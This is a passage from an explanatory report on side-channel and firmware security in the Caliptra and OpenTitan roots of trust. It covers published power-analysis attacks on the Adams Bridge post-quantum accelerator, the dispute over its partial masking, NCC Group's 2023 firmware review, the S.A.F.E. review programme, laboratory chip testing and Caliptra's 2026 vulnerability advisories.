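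*Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post Quantum Cryptography Hardware* reports the designers' claim that CPA on one butterfly would require 2⁴⁶ guesses for ML-DSA and 2⁹⁶ for ML-KEM. The first figure is the number of combinations of two 23-bit values, and the second is that of eight 12-bit values. Both assume that the attacker has no quicker way to narrow down the guesses. Even on that assumption, 2⁴⁶ is a modest margin, because a large group of computers could work through that many guesses (about 70 trillion), although the attacker would have to compare each one with many traces. CHIPS Alliance's own threat model treats any cryptographic algorithm with less than 128 bits of security as providing none.

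The designers also tested the circuit on an FPGA running at 10 MHz, with an oscilloscope taking 156 million samples per second. They applied TVLA to point-wise multiplication and the INTT, for both ML-DSA and ML-KEM. All t-values stayed within ±4.5 over a million traces. In *Adams Bridge Accelerator*, Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026) conclude that the countermeasures eliminate first-order leakage in "critical datapaths".

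If the testers divided the million traces equally, they could expect to detect a difference of about 0.9% of the noise's standard deviation. This test is much more sensitive than the P-384 private key test, but it covers only two operations rather than a complete signature, and it doesn't cover the generation of y. The INTT result is also harder to interpret than the multiplication result, because shuffling weakens a difference in average power without necessarily removing it. The later stages might still fail with more traces or a quieter chip.

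### The cost, and why the designers stopped there

Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut put the cost of the countermeasures at about six times the area, 37% more time for ML-DSA signing and 10% more for ML-KEM. CHIPS Alliance's specifications show where these figures come from:

| Measure | Unprotected | Protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA logic, version 2.0 | 0.0146 mm² | 0.0921 mm² | 6.3 times as large |
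| ML-DSA logic and memory, version 2.0 | 0.0366 mm² | 0.114 mm² | 3.1 times as large |
| One attempt at an ML-DSA signature | 26,600 cycles | 36,700 cycles | 38% |
| ML-DSA key generation | 15,600 cycles | 15,600 cycles | None |
| ML-KEM encapsulation (creating a shared key) | 7,930 cycles | 8,509 cycles | 7% |
| ML-KEM decapsulation (recovering it) | 11,054 cycles | 12,117 cycles | 10% |

The countermeasures make the logic six times as large, but the memory stays the same size, so the whole accelerator becomes about three times as large. Key generation takes no longer with the countermeasures, which suggests that it does not use the slower masked circuit. An attacker can learn less from key generation, because the chip repeats the same calculation each time it regenerates a key.

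The version 2.1 edition of CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives an area of 0.1096 mm² for protected ML-DSA and ML-KEM together, slightly less than the 0.114 mm² for ML-DSA alone in version 2.0.

The designers left some operations unmasked mainly because masking increases area and delay. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut write that existing solutions can multiply the area-delay product by as much as 4,569. But that is the worst case they cite, and masking the rest of the INTT would add far less overhead than masking the whole algorithm.

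A rough calculation shows that speed alone did not rule out masking the whole INTT. The countermeasures add 10,100 cycles to each signature attempt. If all of these cycles came from the one masked INTT stage, and masking each of the other seven added as many, an attempt would take 107,400 cycles. At an average of 3.85 attempts, a signature would take about 1 millisecond at 400 MHz. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut give 1.8 milliseconds for P-384, which Caliptra already uses.

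Masking the hash core, the generation of y and the checks on z would add more overhead, because those steps require conversions between arithmetic and Boolean shares. OpenTitan's planned masked program masks these steps too, but it needs more than twenty times as many cycles as Adams Bridge for an average signature. Caliptra's designers chose speed and protected the steps they considered most exposed.

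Masking may also be possible with a faster, smaller circuit. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2026), in *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA*, propose a first-order masked reduction circuit that they report is 12.1 times as fast as Caliptra's. On an FPGA, it uses 86.7% fewer lookup tables (the FPGA's basic logic elements) and 94.5% fewer registers. If those savings carry over to a manufactured chip, Caliptra's designers could use the freed area to mask more of the INTT.

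## Attacks on Caliptra's post-quantum accelerator and the dispute over its masking

Outside researchers have found leakage in three versions of Adams Bridge. In 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked a version without countermeasures and recovered secret values from measured traces. Saarinen simulated the first protected release. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) analysed a later version that also supports ML-KEM. Neither of these two studies recovered secret values from measured traces.

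### The attack on the unprotected version

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, both at Florida Atlantic University, loaded the accelerator onto an FPGA board made for power analysis and recorded 10,000 power traces while it signed known messages. The accelerator's code, which Saarinen dates to late October 2024, had neither masking nor shuffling, and the project's documentation did not claim that it resisted side-channel attacks.

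The attack targets point-wise multiplication, in which the chip multiplies each secret number by a known one. For every possible value of a secret number, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh predicted the contents of two registers. One holds the 46-bit product, and the other holds a partial sum that the circuit computes while reducing the product modulo q.

The product register can produce false matches. Doubling a binary number moves its bits one place to the left without changing how many are 1. If the known number is 5 and the secret is 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary. A wrong guess of 6 gives 30, or 11110, which also has four ones, so the predicted power use is the same. The second register can separate such guesses because the reduction adds different groups of the product's bits together.

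After 10,000 traces, the correct value had the highest correlation at both registers. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh report that two earlier CPA attacks needed 66,000 and 70,000 traces against a different hardware design, which implemented the scheme that became ML-DSA.

### Why clearing the registers helped the attacker

Zeroization means overwriting secrets with zeros when the chip no longer needs them. Caliptra's accelerator does this to its internal registers after generating a key or signing, as FIPS rules require.

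But clearing the registers also means an attacker knows what they contain when the next operation starts. Power use depends on how many bits change, so the attacker needs both the old value and the new one to predict it. If the old value is zero, the number of changed bits is the number of ones in the new value, and the attacker has to guess only that value. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh say this halves the number of guesses. The reduction could be much larger, because if the register still held a product involving another secret number, the attacker would have to guess both numbers together, and two 23-bit numbers have about 70 trillion combinations.

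Clearing directly helps only with the first product in each of the four multipliers, because every later product replaces another product. However, an attacker who has found the first secret number can calculate the product it left in the register and attack the next number the same way.

A designer can avoid this problem by wiping registers with random data, as OpenTitan's OTBN does. This still erases the old secret, but the attacker no longer knows the starting value.

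### Deterministic signing and rejected attempts

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh also blame deterministic signing, in which the random-looking secret y depends only on the key and the message. They argue that fresh randomness would make c unpredictable and greatly weaken the attack. This overstates the protection. CPA requires inputs that are known and varied, and a random c still qualifies because it varies between signatures and anyone can compute it from the finished signature, however the chip chose y.

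Deterministic signing makes it easier to average traces of the same message, because the number of rejected attempts repeats and the traces line up.

Rejected attempts could be a greater obstacle in practice. A signature reveals c only for the successful attempt, and the registers start at zero only for the first attempt, so an attacker who relied on that starting value could use only signatures that succeeded on the first attempt. Saarinen puts the chance of success at 26% per attempt, so collecting 10,000 usable traces would take about 38,000 signatures.

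The number of signatures an attack needs matters because some of Caliptra's keys rarely sign. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh assume that the attacker can load different firmware and make Caliptra sign a new certificate each time. But Caliptra accepts only firmware signed with approved keys, so an attacker could load only a limited number of versions. The LDevID key also signs just once per cold boot. The runtime alias key is a more realistic target because it signs a new certificate whenever another part of the chip requests a DPE key.

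### From single numbers to the whole key

In their abstract, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh say that an attacker can extract Caliptra's ML-DSA secret keys with 10,000 traces. Their results show that individual secret numbers can be recovered, and in their list of contributions they refer to "partial secret key coefficients". The transformed s1 contains 1,792 such numbers, and they do not report recovering all of them. They give a success rate of 99.99%, although their plots use the same figure as a statistical significance level. If each number had a 99.99% chance of being correct, the chance of getting all 1,792 right would be about 84%.

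Recovering a whole key, rather than single numbers, is still plausible. The chip uses every secret number in every signature, so an attacker could reuse the same traces for all of them. Mistakes would also be easy to notice, because a correct set of 256 numbers transforms back into coefficients between −2 and 2, while one wrong number would change all 256 coefficients and push many of them far outside that range.

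An attacker may not need all the numbers, because knowing that the coefficients are small makes up for some of the missing information. In a simulation, Iskander and Kirah recovered the secret every time from 64 of a polynomial's 256 transformed numbers when all 64 were correct. The success rate fell to 47% when each number had a 1% chance of being wrong, and to 6% when the chance was 5%.

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh argue that an attacker who has s1 could work out the other secret values and forge signatures. Their experiment is good evidence that someone with ordinary laboratory equipment could extract the key from the unprotected accelerator. It provides little evidence about later versions, which mask the multiplication it targeted. The designers do not appear to have answered the attack directly, and Iskander and Kirah point out that the designers' 2026 paper does not cite it.

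### Saarinen's simulation of the protected version

Adams Bridge has its own version numbers. Version 1.0, released in May 2025, supported only ML-DSA and included masking and shuffling. Two weeks later, Saarinen, of Tampere University, presented an analysis of it at a hardware security conference. Saarinen has also published research from PQShield, a company that sells post-quantum hardware and so competes with open designs.

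Saarinen ran the RTL in a simulator and counted how many of the circuit's stored bits changed in each clock cycle, using that count in place of measured power. Simulating one signature took about a minute. TVLA on 11,000 of these traces found strong leakage in several places:

| Clock cycle | What the circuit was handling | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2,783 | The secret key, as the circuit unpacked it for the NTT | 185.5 |
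| 6,456 | The result of an addition in a masked butterfly | −54.2 |
| 7,118 | A conversion between types of share in a masked butterfly | 63.7 |
| 11,042 | The result of an addition in point-wise multiplication | 80.9 |

The largest value is expected, because the accelerator unpacks the key without masking it. CPA does not work during unpacking, because the chip does not combine the key with a changing input. The designers give a similar reason for leaving key generation unprotected, describing it as "inherently secure against CPA-style attacks".

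Other methods do not need a changing input. In a profiled attack, the attacker first studies a similar chip with known keys and learns what each value looks like in a trace. The attacker can also average many traces of the target, because the chip unpacks the same key for every signature. Even so, Saarinen says exploiting the leakage may be difficult because so many bits move together. The presentation includes no key recovery.

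The other three leaks are harder to explain, because they occur in circuits that are supposed to be masked. Saarinen suggests that these circuits may contain bugs. Yet Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, two of the designers, found no leakage from point-wise multiplication or the INTT in a million FPGA traces.

Noise could explain why the two tests disagree. If both tests divided their traces equally, Saarinen's smallest value in the table corresponds to a difference about as large as the variation among the simulated traces. The designers' test could miss that difference only if the noise on the FPGA were more than 100 times greater than this variation. That is possible, because simulated traces contain almost no noise, but the designers may also have tested a later version with a flaw fixed. Running the same simulation on the version they measured would help distinguish between these explanations.

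Independent measurements have also become more expensive. The announcement of Saarinen's talk mentioned both FPGA tests and simulation, but the protected design had grown to about 330,000 lookup tables and no longer fit on the board used in the 2025 attack. Saarinen estimated that a suitable board would cost about $10,000.

Saarinen separately reported that the accelerator could accept some malformed signatures unless firmware made an extra check. The project replied that its firmware instructions already covered this and that it would add a warning to the hardware documentation.

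### The designers' case for partial masking

Saarinen argues more broadly that designers should mask the whole algorithm systematically instead of adding countermeasures to an unprotected circuit in response to published attacks. The Microsoft designers regard partial masking as a deliberate compromise. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut call it a hybrid approach and say that masking makes a single INTT stage take four times as long. They also note that researchers have published more than ten attacks on implementations of ML-DSA's predecessor, and that some of these attacks can extract a secret from a single execution.

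The designers also accept that the later stages leak. Iskander and Kirah quote them as saying that "leakage naturally emerges in the unmasked layers", but that exploiting it is "entirely impractical" for an attacker who has not profiled the chip. The designers argue that such an attacker would have to test 2⁴⁶ combinations of values for one ML-DSA butterfly while also dealing with the shuffling.

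Excluding profiled attacks makes the designers' task much easier but is hard to justify for a chip sold in large numbers. An attacker may be able to buy identical chips to study, and anyone can load the public RTL onto an FPGA with keys they choose. But a profile made on an FPGA might not match a finished chip well, because their wiring and noise differ.

### How much protection the shuffling gives

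Ray Iskander of Verdict Security and Khaled Kirah of Ain Shams University in Cairo accept partial masking as a legitimate compromise but dispute the designers' estimate of its strength.

The circuit that controls the shuffling receives six random bits for each INTT stage. Four bits choose one of 16 blocks of memory, and the other two choose one of four starting points within a block. This allows 64 possible orders, whereas a fully random order would need about 296 bits. The designers also count 64 orders, so the disagreement is about how much protection the shuffling provides.

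The designers multiply together the 64 possible orders for each stage, which gives 64⁷, or about 4.4 trillion, for the seven unmasked stages of ML-DSA. Iskander and Kirah reply that an attacker can deal with the stages one at a time. If the attacker can check each stage's order separately, there are at most 7 × 64, or 448, orders to try. No published proof supports the designers' multiplication, but Iskander and Kirah acknowledge that the question is still open for this kind of circuit.

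Their second objection is that a random starting point leaves most operations next to their usual neighbours, so an attacker who learns when one operation happens can work out when many others do. In Iskander and Kirah's model, shuffling multiplies the number of traces needed by 4,096 if all positions in the sequence look alike. If each position has its own recognizable power level, varying by about 30% of the noise, the factor falls to 7.3. A fully random order would keep it at 4,096. The 30% is an assumption, and they know of no measurement of this effect on Adams Bridge.

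### Attacks that combine the whole transform

The designers' figure of 2⁴⁶ guesses is for an attacker who tests one butterfly at a time. Iskander and Kirah consider an attacker who uses belief propagation, an algorithm that combines weak evidence about many connected values. The attacker first uses the traces to estimate rough probabilities for each value in the INTT. Each butterfly turns two inputs into their sum and a multiple of their difference, so evidence about one value changes the probabilities for the values connected to it. The algorithm passes updated probabilities back and forth through the transform until they settle.

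Iskander and Kirah simulated this method on the complete ML-KEM transform, which has 896 butterflies. The method recovered all 256 coefficients in every trial once the total signal reached a certain level. An attacker would need about 1.1 million traces to reach that level at the leakage they first found in their RTL simulation, or about 3.1 million at the lower leakage they found after correcting their test data.

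The simulation favors the attacker because it assumes perfect knowledge of the noise and treats every value as leaking independently. It also leaves out the shuffling, which Iskander and Kirah handle separately by repeating the calculation for each possible order. That method may underestimate the difficulty of the attack. If the chip chooses new starting points for every operation, as shuffling is meant to do, an attacker who combines a million traces has to work out the order in each of them.

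The exact form of the method is not practical for ML-DSA, because ML-DSA uses much larger numbers. Approximate versions might work, but Iskander and Kirah have not tested one. They cite an attack by Bronchain and colleagues on a software implementation of ML-DSA's predecessor. The attack gathers weak evidence about the key over many signatures, and it still worked when the software shuffled its operations.

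### The 37-bit gap and the corrected claims

Iskander and Kirah's best-known figure is the 37-bit gap between the designers' estimate and their own. They round the 448 possible orders up to 512, or 2⁹, and compare this with the designers' 2⁴⁶.

The designers' number counts guesses about the values in one butterfly, while Iskander and Kirah's counts runs of belief propagation. Each run would take so much computation for ML-DSA that they put the total at about 2⁷⁰ operations, far more than 2⁴⁶. They also state that the gap between the two numbers does not depend on how much the chip leaks, so it cannot measure how safe a particular chip is. The gap shows that the designers' argument covers only one kind of attack, not that an attack has become 2³⁷ times easier. The analysis does not recover a key from a device.

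The September 2026 version of the paper withdraws or reverses many earlier claims:

| Question | Earlier versions | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the butterfly registers pass TVLA in the masked round? | Yes, with a largest t-value of 3.36 | No, with 5.98 for the same number of traces |
| Is recovery impossible without measurements of the stage nearest the input? | Yes | No, but it may take about 10 times as many traces |
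| Would masking three consecutive middle stages prevent recovery? | Yes | No, but it would take about four times as many traces |
| Would the method recover an ML-DSA key under favourable assumptions? | Yes, in every case | Withdrawn, because the estimate used results from a small ML-KEM test |

The first correction, which matters most to the dispute over the masking, fixed errors in the original test data that set half of the 256 coefficients to zero and made the random masks depend on the data. After the fix, the largest t-value was 5.98 for 1,000 traces in each set and 13.18 for 10,000. This is consistent with Saarinen's finding of leakage in the masked circuits but does not confirm it, because the period Iskander and Kirah tested also includes an unmasked INTT stage that could be the source of the leak.

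In a separate, preliminary study of the masked circuits, Iskander and Kirah reported 14 places where shares of a secret meet without a register between them. They call these places physically exploitable but have not published an attack that uses them. They say they told the designers about such flaws before the designers' paper appeared in February 2026.

Iskander and Kirah estimate that attacking ML-DSA without profiling would take from about 2²⁷ to 2⁸⁸ operations, depending on the assumptions. The lowest estimate relies on the mistaken assumption that one output of a butterfly determines the other, which would leave the attacker one unknown number instead of two. But if an attacker knows only that a + b = 5 modulo 13, a − b could still be any number from 0 to 12. The estimate of 2²⁷ is therefore not a reliable lower limit.

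### Whether leakage without key recovery is a break

Iskander and Kirah searched the literature again in September 2026 and found no published recovery of a full key from Adams Bridge with its countermeasures switched on. They accept this as a legitimate argument for the designers but not as proof of safety. They think the designers' strongest argument is that nobody has published a belief-propagation attack on any NTT hardware with its countermeasures enabled. The studies described here all used FPGAs or simulations, so they do not show how much a manufactured chip leaks.

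Whether the leakage counts as a break depends on what the designers have promised. A masked circuit is supposed to have no first-order leakage. If the leaks Saarinen found in the masked circuits come from flaws in the masking, that promise has failed, even if nobody can use the leaks to recover a key. If the designers instead promised that an attacker cannot recover the key with a million traces, only a successful attack could disprove the claim.

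The designers' claims differ in scope. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut present their test results under the heading "Adam's Bridge is Secure", while in a later paper Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues claim only to have eliminated first-order leakage in critical parts of the circuit. The unmasked loading of the key is a good reason to reject the first claim, but it contradicts the second only if key loading counts as critical.

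Certification schemes also differ on what counts as a failure. Common Criteria scores only attacks that work, whereas a chip would fail the leakage tests planned for FIPS 140-3 if they found a statistical difference, even without a working attack. The same chip could therefore pass one scheme and fail the other.

No one is known to have broken the protected accelerator. But an unexplained leak is more serious in hardware than in software because, as Saarinen points out, nobody can patch the accelerator once it is in a chip. A server chip may stay in use for many years while attackers develop better methods. Firmware cannot add the missing masking, but it could reduce the number of traces available to an attacker by limiting how many signatures are made with each key.

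Caliptra gives each identity both an ECDSA key and an ML-DSA key. A verifier can require valid signatures from both, so an attacker who extracted only the ML-DSA key could not impersonate the chip. According to Saarinen, the French and German security agencies recommend combining ML-DSA with an older algorithm such as ECDSA. The combination would protect against an undiscovered weakness in the accelerator until quantum computers can break ECDSA.

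## Who reviews the two designs and what they have found

The researchers who attacked Adams Bridge worked from public code and published what they found. Most other reviewers of Caliptra and OpenTitan work for companies that build or buy the chips, or for laboratories that cooperate with those companies. These reviewers get better access and sometimes manufactured chips, but outsiders see only the results the companies and laboratories choose to publish.

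### Who can change the designs

Contributors to Caliptra must first sign a free agreement that licenses their code to the project. CHIPS Alliance says the working group holds an open call every Thursday. Under the three-quarters rule for major disputes, it takes two of the four founding companies to block a decision. All four design data-center chips, so they know what a root of trust has to do there, but any countermeasure they adopt also takes up area on their own chips and slows them down.

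lowRISC maintains OpenTitan's code. In March 2026, Google counted more than 275 contributors and 29,200 code changes, up from 2,500 changes at the public launch in 2019. These figures show how active the project is, but not how many of the contributors have checked the masking.

### What the automated tests check

OpenTitan runs more than 40,000 tests every night. Google reports coverage above 90% for the individual blocks and for the whole Earl Grey design. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercise, and functional coverage is the share of planned situations that they reach. Neither measures leakage, because a circuit that leaks its key produces the same outputs as one that doesn't and can pass every functional test.

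The project has a separate set of more than 230 tests for side channels and fault injection. Some isolate one small operation, such as a single run of KMAC or a single branch instruction. Others run the finished cryptography library to check whether its countermeasures work in normal use. Whenever someone proposes a change to the code, lowRISC runs this test software on FPGAs and compares the results with known answers. This checks only that the test software still works, so a change that weakened the masking could pass, and engineers might not notice until they next recorded traces.

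For Caliptra 2.2, lowRISC, Google and Microsoft have extended the functional tests for AES, KMAC, the random number generator, two communication interfaces and the processor core, according to the programme CHIPS Alliance published for the October 2026 conference. The tests use constrained-random testing, in which a program generates many random inputs within set rules and records which situations the inputs reach. The programme gives no coverage figures or bug counts. It does not list Adams Bridge among the blocks tested, though the list may be incomplete.

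### NCC Group's review of Caliptra's firmware

The most detailed public review of Caliptra's firmware dates from before version 1.0. Microsoft hired NCC Group in 2023, and two consultants spent 30 person-days on the work between mid-August and mid-September. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, report 26 findings:

| Severity | Findings |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
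| High | 2 |
| Medium | 5 |
| Low | 6 |
| Informational | 13 |

NCC Group's consultants reviewed the boot code in ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware. The RTL was outside the agreed scope, but they consulted it when needed and briefly checked that the elliptic-curve circuit rejects invalid inputs. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) gives the version as 0.9, so the review could not cover Adams Bridge or the larger subsystem that arrived with version 2.0.

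Microsoft had asked the consultants to check whether signing in the DICE Protection Environment (DPE) could leak the UDS or the CDIs, and none of the 26 findings describes such a leak. However, the consultants worked from source code and did not record power traces. Reading firmware can reveal a calculation whose running time depends on a secret, but not how much a circuit's power use depends on one.

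They did find a timing leak elsewhere in DPE. DPE keeps a record, called a context, for each component that uses it, and a component proves that it owns a context by supplying a secret 16-byte number. The firmware took longer to check this number when more of its first bytes were correct. An attacker who measured the delay could work out the number one byte at a time, in at most 4,096 attempts (256 for each of the 16 bytes) instead of up to 2¹²⁸. The attacker could then impersonate another component, but only one with the same access rights. The Caliptra team switched to a comparison that always takes the same time.

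#### Checking one piece of firmware and running another

One of the two high-severity flaws could have let Caliptra run unsigned firmware. To verify firmware, the ROM computed its hash with an accelerator that the rest of the chip could also use. A lock was supposed to prevent both from using it at once, but the ROM checked the lock in two separate steps. If other firmware on the chip released the lock and took it back at the right moments, the ROM would proceed as if it had exclusive use of the accelerator. The other firmware could then make the accelerator hash a clean copy while the ROM loaded a malicious one.

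Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because what the chip checks is not what it later uses. The Caliptra team fixed it by moving firmware verification to a hash circuit that the rest of the chip cannot reach.

The other high-severity flaw was in DPE. One component could change a setting that another component's key depended on, after the second component had received its certificate but before it signed. DPE would then sign with a key that did not match the certificate, and an outsider would reject the attestation. A related medium-severity flaw was more useful for deception, because an attacker could delete contexts in a certain order to make a component's certificate show descent from unrelated software. Neither attack required knowing a key.

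#### The fault countermeasures

Caliptra's main defence against fault injection at the time was a counter in its software. A protected function increases the counter when it runs, and the code that called it then checks the count. If an attacker makes the chip skip the function, for example by briefly disturbing the power supply, the count is wrong and the chip stops. Random delays before and after the call make it harder to time the disturbance.

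Kisliakov and colleagues found that developers had to mark each function they wanted the counter to protect, and had missed some, including the check that stops an attacker from installing old firmware with known flaws. Only the ROM itself used the counter, not the libraries it called. The counter also did not protect against an attack that changes a value as the chip reads it, such as the setting that records whether debugging is locked.

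Some checks that looked stronger in the source code had little effect once compiled. The developers meant the chip to read an important value, wait a random time, and read it again. In the compiled code, both reads happened before the delay and were a fixed number of clock cycles apart, so an attacker who could disturb the first read would know exactly when to disturb the second.

The Caliptra team corrected these problems, and Google proposed protecting two more functions after seeing the first draft. Kisliakov and colleagues still compare such software defences to "whack-a-mole", because each one covers a single spot in a large program. They recommend adding hardware, such as sensors that detect sudden voltage changes. Software delays only make each attempt less likely to succeed, and an attacker who has the chip can keep trying until one does. CHIPS Alliance later added security countermeasures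 for the processor core to its roadmap for version 2.1.

#### What was fixed and what the review left open

NCC Group checked the fixes in the second week of October 2023 and marked every finding as resolved. For one finding, the team documented the original behaviour instead of changing it. DPE normally replaces a context's secret number after each use, but it keeps the old number if a command fails, because the component would have no way to get the new one.

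The consultants also found code that wiped data from memory by overwriting it with zeros. A compiler may remove the overwrite if the program never reads that memory again, which leaves the data in place. The data in the cases they examined was not sensitive, and the team switched to a method that compilers do not remove.

Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors, and the consultants found only one such error, with low impact. But Rust lets programmers switch off its protections in marked "unsafe" blocks. The firmware had hundreds of these, and the consultants had time to review only those an attacker could most easily reach. They also had to work from an outdated DPE specification, because the current draft was open only to members of the standards body.

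Kisliakov and colleagues' broadest objection was to the way Caliptra received its firmware. Another processor on the chip loaded it, and Caliptra could not measure the code that processor was already running, so Caliptra would not be the true starting point for the chip's measurements. They urged the project to let Caliptra load its own firmware from storage.

### The S.A.F.E. programme

NCC Group carried out this review under S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a programme that the Open Compute Project launched in 2023 to give data-center buyers some assurance about firmware whose source code they cannot inspect. NCC Group helped design the programme and is one of its approved reviewers.

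A device maker chooses an approved reviewer and gives it source code, design documents and access to engineers. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe three levels of review, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Flaws that let an attacker take over one component |
| Scope 2 | The way components interact, and which of them trust each other |
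| Scope 3 | Resistance to physical attacks, including fault injection and side channels |

A buyer who sees that a product has been through S.A.F.E. therefore needs to know which scope applied, because only Scope 3 includes side channels. As an example of what Scope 3 can find, Kondziela and colleagues, all of NCC Group, describe a recent review in which they injected faults into a device's main chip to bypass its firmware checks. They soon showed that such an attack was plausible.

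In a S.A.F.E. review, the reviewer writes a detailed report for the device maker, checks the fixes, and can then produce a short public report. The reviewer does not pass or fail the device. The maker decides whether to publish the short report, but must publish it to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement. The endorsement covers one combination of product and firmware, and any changes in a new release need another review. The Open Compute Project lists reviewed devices as "approved" products on its marketplace, which a buyer could easily mistake for a pass.

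The published short report for Caliptra covers NCC Group's 2023 review of the ROM, first mutable code and runtime firmware. CHIPS Alliance says in a presentation about the project that S.A.F.E. reviewers have also audited the RTL. Outsiders most need to see that review because Caliptra's masking is in the RTL, but no public report on it had surfaced by early December 2026. It is therefore unclear who examined the RTL, which version they saw, or whether they looked for side channels.

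### Fraunhofer AISEC's tests of manufactured chips

Fraunhofer AISEC, working with Google and lowRISC, ran laboratory tests on engineering samples and production chips of OpenTitan's Earl Grey. NCC Group's review of Caliptra did not include this kind of testing. Unlike an FPGA, the Earl Grey chips include analog countermeasures, such as deliberate variation in clock timing.

The laboratory assumed a very capable attacker. It opened the chips with chemicals and precision milling, then located the security-critical circuits by the faint light that transistors emit when they switch. It measured side-channel leakage at close range and tried to cause errors with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The tests covered OTBN, the memories, the main processor and the cryptographic accelerators. For each part, the laboratory investigated whether an attacker could extract keys or alter a program's execution.

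Fraunhofer AISEC has published almost nothing about the results. Its account includes no trace counts or t-values and does not identify any circuit that leaked or any fault that worked. In a summary, the institute says the work "led to several hardening measures" that will benefit future chips and deployments, but it does not name them.

The laboratory evidently found something worth improving. Existing chips can receive any improvements made in software, but the chips already in Chromebooks will never have any that need new silicon. The engineers may also have made some changes between the engineering samples and the production chips. This doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were or whether any remain.

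Fraunhofer AISEC concludes that the production chip "has been scrutinized" with state-of-the-art techniques, but does not say that the chip resisted them. The laboratory also argues that others can reproduce its results because the design and test software are open. Anyone with the equipment can run the same tests, but the laboratory's results are not published for comparison.

The laboratory does not say who paid for the work. lowRISC supplied test firmware and advice, and Nuvoton's design team also took part. Such help makes an evaluation more thorough because the testers can trigger exactly the operation they want to measure. The laboratory joined the OpenTitan coalition in June 2026. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, lowRISC's chief executive says that open designs need "ruthless, independent testing". Membership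 does not prevent the laboratory from testing ruthlessly, but readers could judge its independence more easily if it published its measurements.

Even without figures, this is the best evidence about manufactured chips from either project. No laboratory test of a manufactured Caliptra chip was public by early December 2026.

### How the projects disclose flaws

Both projects ask people who find a flaw to report it privately. Under OpenTitan's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy*, lowRISC replies within three working days and credits the finder once it has resolved the problem. The policy asks the finder to keep the flaw private until a fix exists and users have had a "reasonable period" to apply it, but sets no deadline.

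Since September 2026, European law has set deadlines for lowRISC to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. lowRISC must notify European authorities within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain of such a flaw, then send an assessment within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. These deadlines would not apply to a side-channel leak demonstrated only in a laboratory.

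Caliptra assigns its own entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. OpenPRoT, a related open firmware project, adapted its disclosure policy from Caliptra's, so the two may work similarly. OpenPRoT keeps a serious flaw secret for at most 90 days. The project has 30 days to write a fix, and companies that use the code have 60 more to distribute it. Companies can get early warning if they have a listed product and a licence to use the project's trademark.

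This secrecy is hard to maintain in an open project because the fix appears in public code. OpenPRoT tells developers to describe what they changed without mentioning that it concerns security. An attacker who reads every change might still recognize a security fix.

A schedule of 90 days also does little for flaws in the ROM or the circuits, which a chipmaker cannot repair in finished chips.

### Flaws found in Caliptra in 2026

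Caliptra published at least five advisories between June and August 2026. The severity scores, out of 10, are the project's own:

| Month | Flaw | Severity | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Caliptra could accept unverified firmware for the subsystem's second processor | 7.2 | Runtime firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 |
| June | An authentication tag could leave out the start of an encrypted message | 5.1 | Runtime firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 |
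| July | Commands with unchecked memory addresses could put the block out of service | 6.8 | Runtime firmware 2.1.0 |
| August | The ROM could load firmware that had changed since it was verified | 5.6 | ROM 2.1.0–2.1.1 |
| August | Permission to debug one chip could work on another | 1.8 | ROM 2.0.0–2.0.2 and 2.1.0–2.1.1; firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 |

The August flaw in the ROM is the most relevant to attestation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), the ROM did not check that new firmware was in the memory area meant for it. An attacker who controlled the second processor could point the ROM to a different area and change the firmware after the ROM had verified it. Caliptra would then run the changed firmware but still report the hash of the original, so an outsider would receive a false report with a genuine signature from a genuine chip.

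This is the same kind of error NCC Group found in 2023, in which Caliptra verified one piece of firmware and ran another. The score of 5.6 reflects how much an attacker needs beforehand, including control of the second processor and access to unprotected memory. It is also based on the assumption that no other system is harmed, although the purpose of attestation is to let other systems rely on the chip. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, had not added its own score when it last updated the entry in August.

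The flaw with the highest score could have helped an attacker meet one of those conditions. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) reproduces the flaw's public record, which calls the second processor the "MCU". When Caliptra updated that processor's firmware without a restart, it misread the result of one of its functions, so firmware could bypass verification. On a chip with both flaws, an attacker might in principle have used this one to take over the second processor and then the other to take over Caliptra.

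Lutra Security's *AES-256-GCM Authentication Tag Does Not Cover First Ciphertext Blocks* (2026) traces the authentication tag flaw in AES-GCM to a missing step in the firmware. If a message had no unencrypted data attached, the firmware failed to save the circuit's progress after the first part of the message, so someone could alter that part without changing the tag. Engineers had run leakage tests on the same calculation, but those tests could not reveal that the firmware was using the circuit wrongly.

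The remaining two flaws give an attacker less. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a privileged user put Caliptra out of service. Any further effects depend on how the chipmaker has connected the block. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes the debugging flaw, which requires access to the service that signs the chipmaker's debug permissions and affects only chips that trust the same signing key. Unlocking debugging also replaces the UDS, so the attacker would not obtain the chip's identity.

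None of the five flaws involves a side channel. Four of them concern the subsystem that version 2.0 introduced after NCC Group's review. Each new feature adds code that can reach Caliptra's keys or measurements, so the project needs new reviews. CHIPS Alliance says it plans a S.A.F.E. review of the development kit for the second processor's firmware.

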